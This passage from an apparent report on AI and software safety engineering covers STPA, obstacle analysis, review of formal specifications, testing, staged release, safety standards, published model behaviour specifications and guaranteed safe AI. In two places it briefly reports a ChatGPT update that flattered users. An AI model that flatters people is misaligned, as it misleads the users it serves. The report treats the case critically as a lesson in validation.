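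*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives a smaller example from Google Maps. A planned system would receive lists of closed roads and compare each list with the previous one. If a closure failed to reach the map the first time, the next comparison would show no change, so the system would never try again, even though every component had worked as designed. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaw after launch would have taken months.

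Both accounts come from people who promote the method inside Google, and neither has a comparison group. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with two older techniques, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis. They had 21 students apply the techniques to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that prevents aircraft collisions. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but took longer.

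Evidence from practising engineers is thinner. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, reports a blind test in which STPA identified a real problem with a nuclear plant's cooling system that involved no component failure. Thomas teaches STPA, and the slides omit how many other problems the analysts listed. For AI, *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the method using three cases: a statistical early-warning system, a program that learns to give insulin, and image generators. Such cases can show that STPA is usable for AI, but not that it makes AI safer. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that STPA finds requirements other methods miss, but little evidence about how much harm it prevents.

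Obstacle analysis can start from observed failures. Bennaceur and colleagues tested one such framework, REAL, on the simulated braking system. It begins with a program that generates many driving scenarios and searches for ones that violate a requirement. The team discards unrealistic scenarios and groups the rest into obstacles, which are conditions that block a goal. In the simulator, the obstacles were small pedestrians, poor visual contrast and fog. The engineers then choose among the possible repairs.

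This makes trade-offs visible. After the model was adjusted, the car missed fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often. Retraining on 50 examples of failures achieved almost nothing, whereas 1,000 examples of children had solved the problem in normal weather. Bennaceur and colleagues caution that these results don't isolate the effect of REAL, because retraining and cautious braking are standard repairs a team could have tried without it. The search also covers only the conditions someone thought to include in the generator.

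People who will use a system, or live with its decisions, can point out such missing conditions. A night nurse knows about the empty desk, and people who had claimed unemployment benefit in Michigan could have explained why their earnings were uneven. This kind of review has less direct evidence behind it than STPA. The best argument for it is that affected people have often found the problem afterwards, through complaints and lawsuits.

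Expert review of formal specifications is easier to measure. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 300 programming problems with formal specifications. The project found 14 specification errors. The reviewer alone found nine, all in specifications that had already passed a proof. Three more turned up in both the review and the attempts to prove the code correct, and the other two turned up only in the proof attempts.

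AI can do some of this reviewing. In *Vero* (2026), two AI auditors found 38 problems in a set of formal specifications, including an error that had survived manual review. One auditor found 33 and the other 30, with 25 in common. If they missed problems independently, there were about 40 in total (33 × 30 ÷ 25), so together they missed about two. But they may well tend to miss the same problems, in which case they missed more than that.

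### Finding faulty implementations

Tests are the standard way to find implementation errors and are especially important after a change. The National Research Council cites a study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those, almost 80 percent, developers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software. Regression tests, which repeat old tests after every change, are meant to catch such defects.

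Formal proof costs more than testing when a product needs only modest reliability. But the National Research Council argues that proof can become cheaper as the required reliability rises, because the cost of traditional methods can grow exponentially. A supplier of formal methods reports that they helped Lockheed cut the cost of its formal aviation tests by 80 percent, mainly by removing errors before testing began.

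Proof is of limited use for learned components, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of something such as a pedestrian. When these components perform poorly, developers need better training data and tests on new examples, with separate results for groups such as children. Proof and ordinary tests can still cover the code around a model, which is important because five of the six implementation errors in language-model companies' postmortems were faults in ordinary code or configuration.

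Formally verified programs also need tests of what their proofs assume, including the specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates network messages, interrupts disk writes and makes small changes to the program to check whether they violate the specification. It can find 13 of the 16 bugs they reported. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes how engineers compare recordings of a running program with its formal specification whenever the code changes. They found safety violations that existed only in the specification, and bugs in the code that analysing the specification could not have revealed.

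### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal both wrong requirements and faulty implementation, but only if someone looks for the right signs. For example, OpenAI tested its flattering ChatGPT update in a small trial and still launched it, and Google's delay of several weeks didn't help because nobody knew there was anything to check.

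Monitoring a system only against its specification will miss errors in the specification. The hospital could record how quickly the alarm sounds and get perfect results every night. To detect the empty desk, it would have to record when a nurse reaches the patient, which is much closer to the requirement. Monitoring should also continue after a repair, as the federal query into Waymo's school-bus fix illustrates.

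### What the standards require

Three recent standards for AI products require work on both specifications and implementation, in different proportions.

UL 4600 is the safety organisation UL's standard for autonomous vehicles. Koopman and Widen explain that it centres on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the specification, developers must define acceptable risk, and long lists of prompts encourage them to consider unusual conditions. For the implementation, they must provide evidence that the vehicle achieves what the argument claims. Developers have a lot of freedom under this standard because the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means.

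Koopman and Widen add that a driverless car's specification has to cover how the car recognises that it is leaving the conditions it was designed for, and what it does then. Developers could easily overlook this requirement. It is needed because a human pilot is supposed to stay out of extreme weather, but a driverless car has no such person on board.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the whole vehicle and specify what the training and test data must contain. They then verify and validate the component, assemble the evidence into a safety argument and continue to monitor the component in use. Including data requirements in the specification would help with cases like the missed children, because developers would have to state beforehand which pedestrians the data must include.

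UL 3115, from 2026, is broader. According to Gao and colleagues, it covers both physical products, such as medical devices, and purely digital ones, such as customer service chatbots. Its guidelines cover robustness, privacy, bias and transparency, and companies are meant to use them alongside the existing standards for each type of product. Checking robustness is mostly verification, while checking for bias is partly validation because it can reveal a badly chosen target.

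None of these standards has been in use long enough to show whether it reduces harm, and an older example is discouraging. A security evaluation of Microsoft's Windows 2000 took about three years and cost many millions of dollars, yet users still faced many vulnerabilities. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even before its own evaluation. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, after its engineers had analysed likely threats and checked the code with automated tools. The National Research Council explains that the evaluation concentrated on security features and documents, while attackers look for weaknesses anywhere in the product.

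### Behaviour specifications for language models

Some language model developers publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents let outsiders do some validation before anything goes wrong, because anyone can read an instruction and object to it. They also help classify failures afterwards. For example, the flattering ChatGPT update counts as a performance shortfall only because the Model Spec already discouraged flattery.

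That case also shows the limits of a published specification, because OpenAI had written the right requirement but had no launch test for it. Such a document is much more useful if the developer has at least one test for each important instruction and publishes the results.

Many instructions require the model to use judgement or balance one aim against another, so they can't be reduced to a simple test, and two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer complied. The documents also describe what the model should do, which makes them specifications in Jackson's sense. Whether following them leads to good results depends on domain assumptions about who is using the model and why, so reviewers need to examine those assumptions too.

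### Provably safe AI

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees instead of tests. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks for a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

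In this report's terms, the world model contains the domain assumptions, and the safety specification is a formal version of the requirement. Such a proof would cover more than ordinary program verification, which checks only the program against S. It would have exposed the 80 percent threshold in the hospital alarm.

The main objection is that writing the specification and the world model is the hard part. Leveson notes in Communications of the ACM that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist. Ma and colleagues acknowledge, as a related limit of their own work, that no proof can establish that a formal specification matches what people meant. They worked with bug reports for ordinary programs, and a requirement such as "do not harm anyone" is far harder to formalise.

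A proof may also succeed without revealing that the specification is wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude produced verified code for 34 of 81 specifications known to be flawed. It did so for 13 of the 17 that were too weak, for example because they left out a constraint, but for only 21 of the other 64. Omissions were a common type of requirements error in the older studies of software, and a proof is less likely to expose them than any other type.

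Supporters can reply that a partial guarantee is still useful. Engineers can prove that a drug pump never exceeds a maximum dose, or that an agent working in a test environment cannot delete a production database, without a complete theory of harm. AI can also take over more of the proving, which would leave people more time to examine the specification and the world model. They would still have to visit the ward, because a proof that assumes a nurse is always at the desk would not show that the desk is empty at night.
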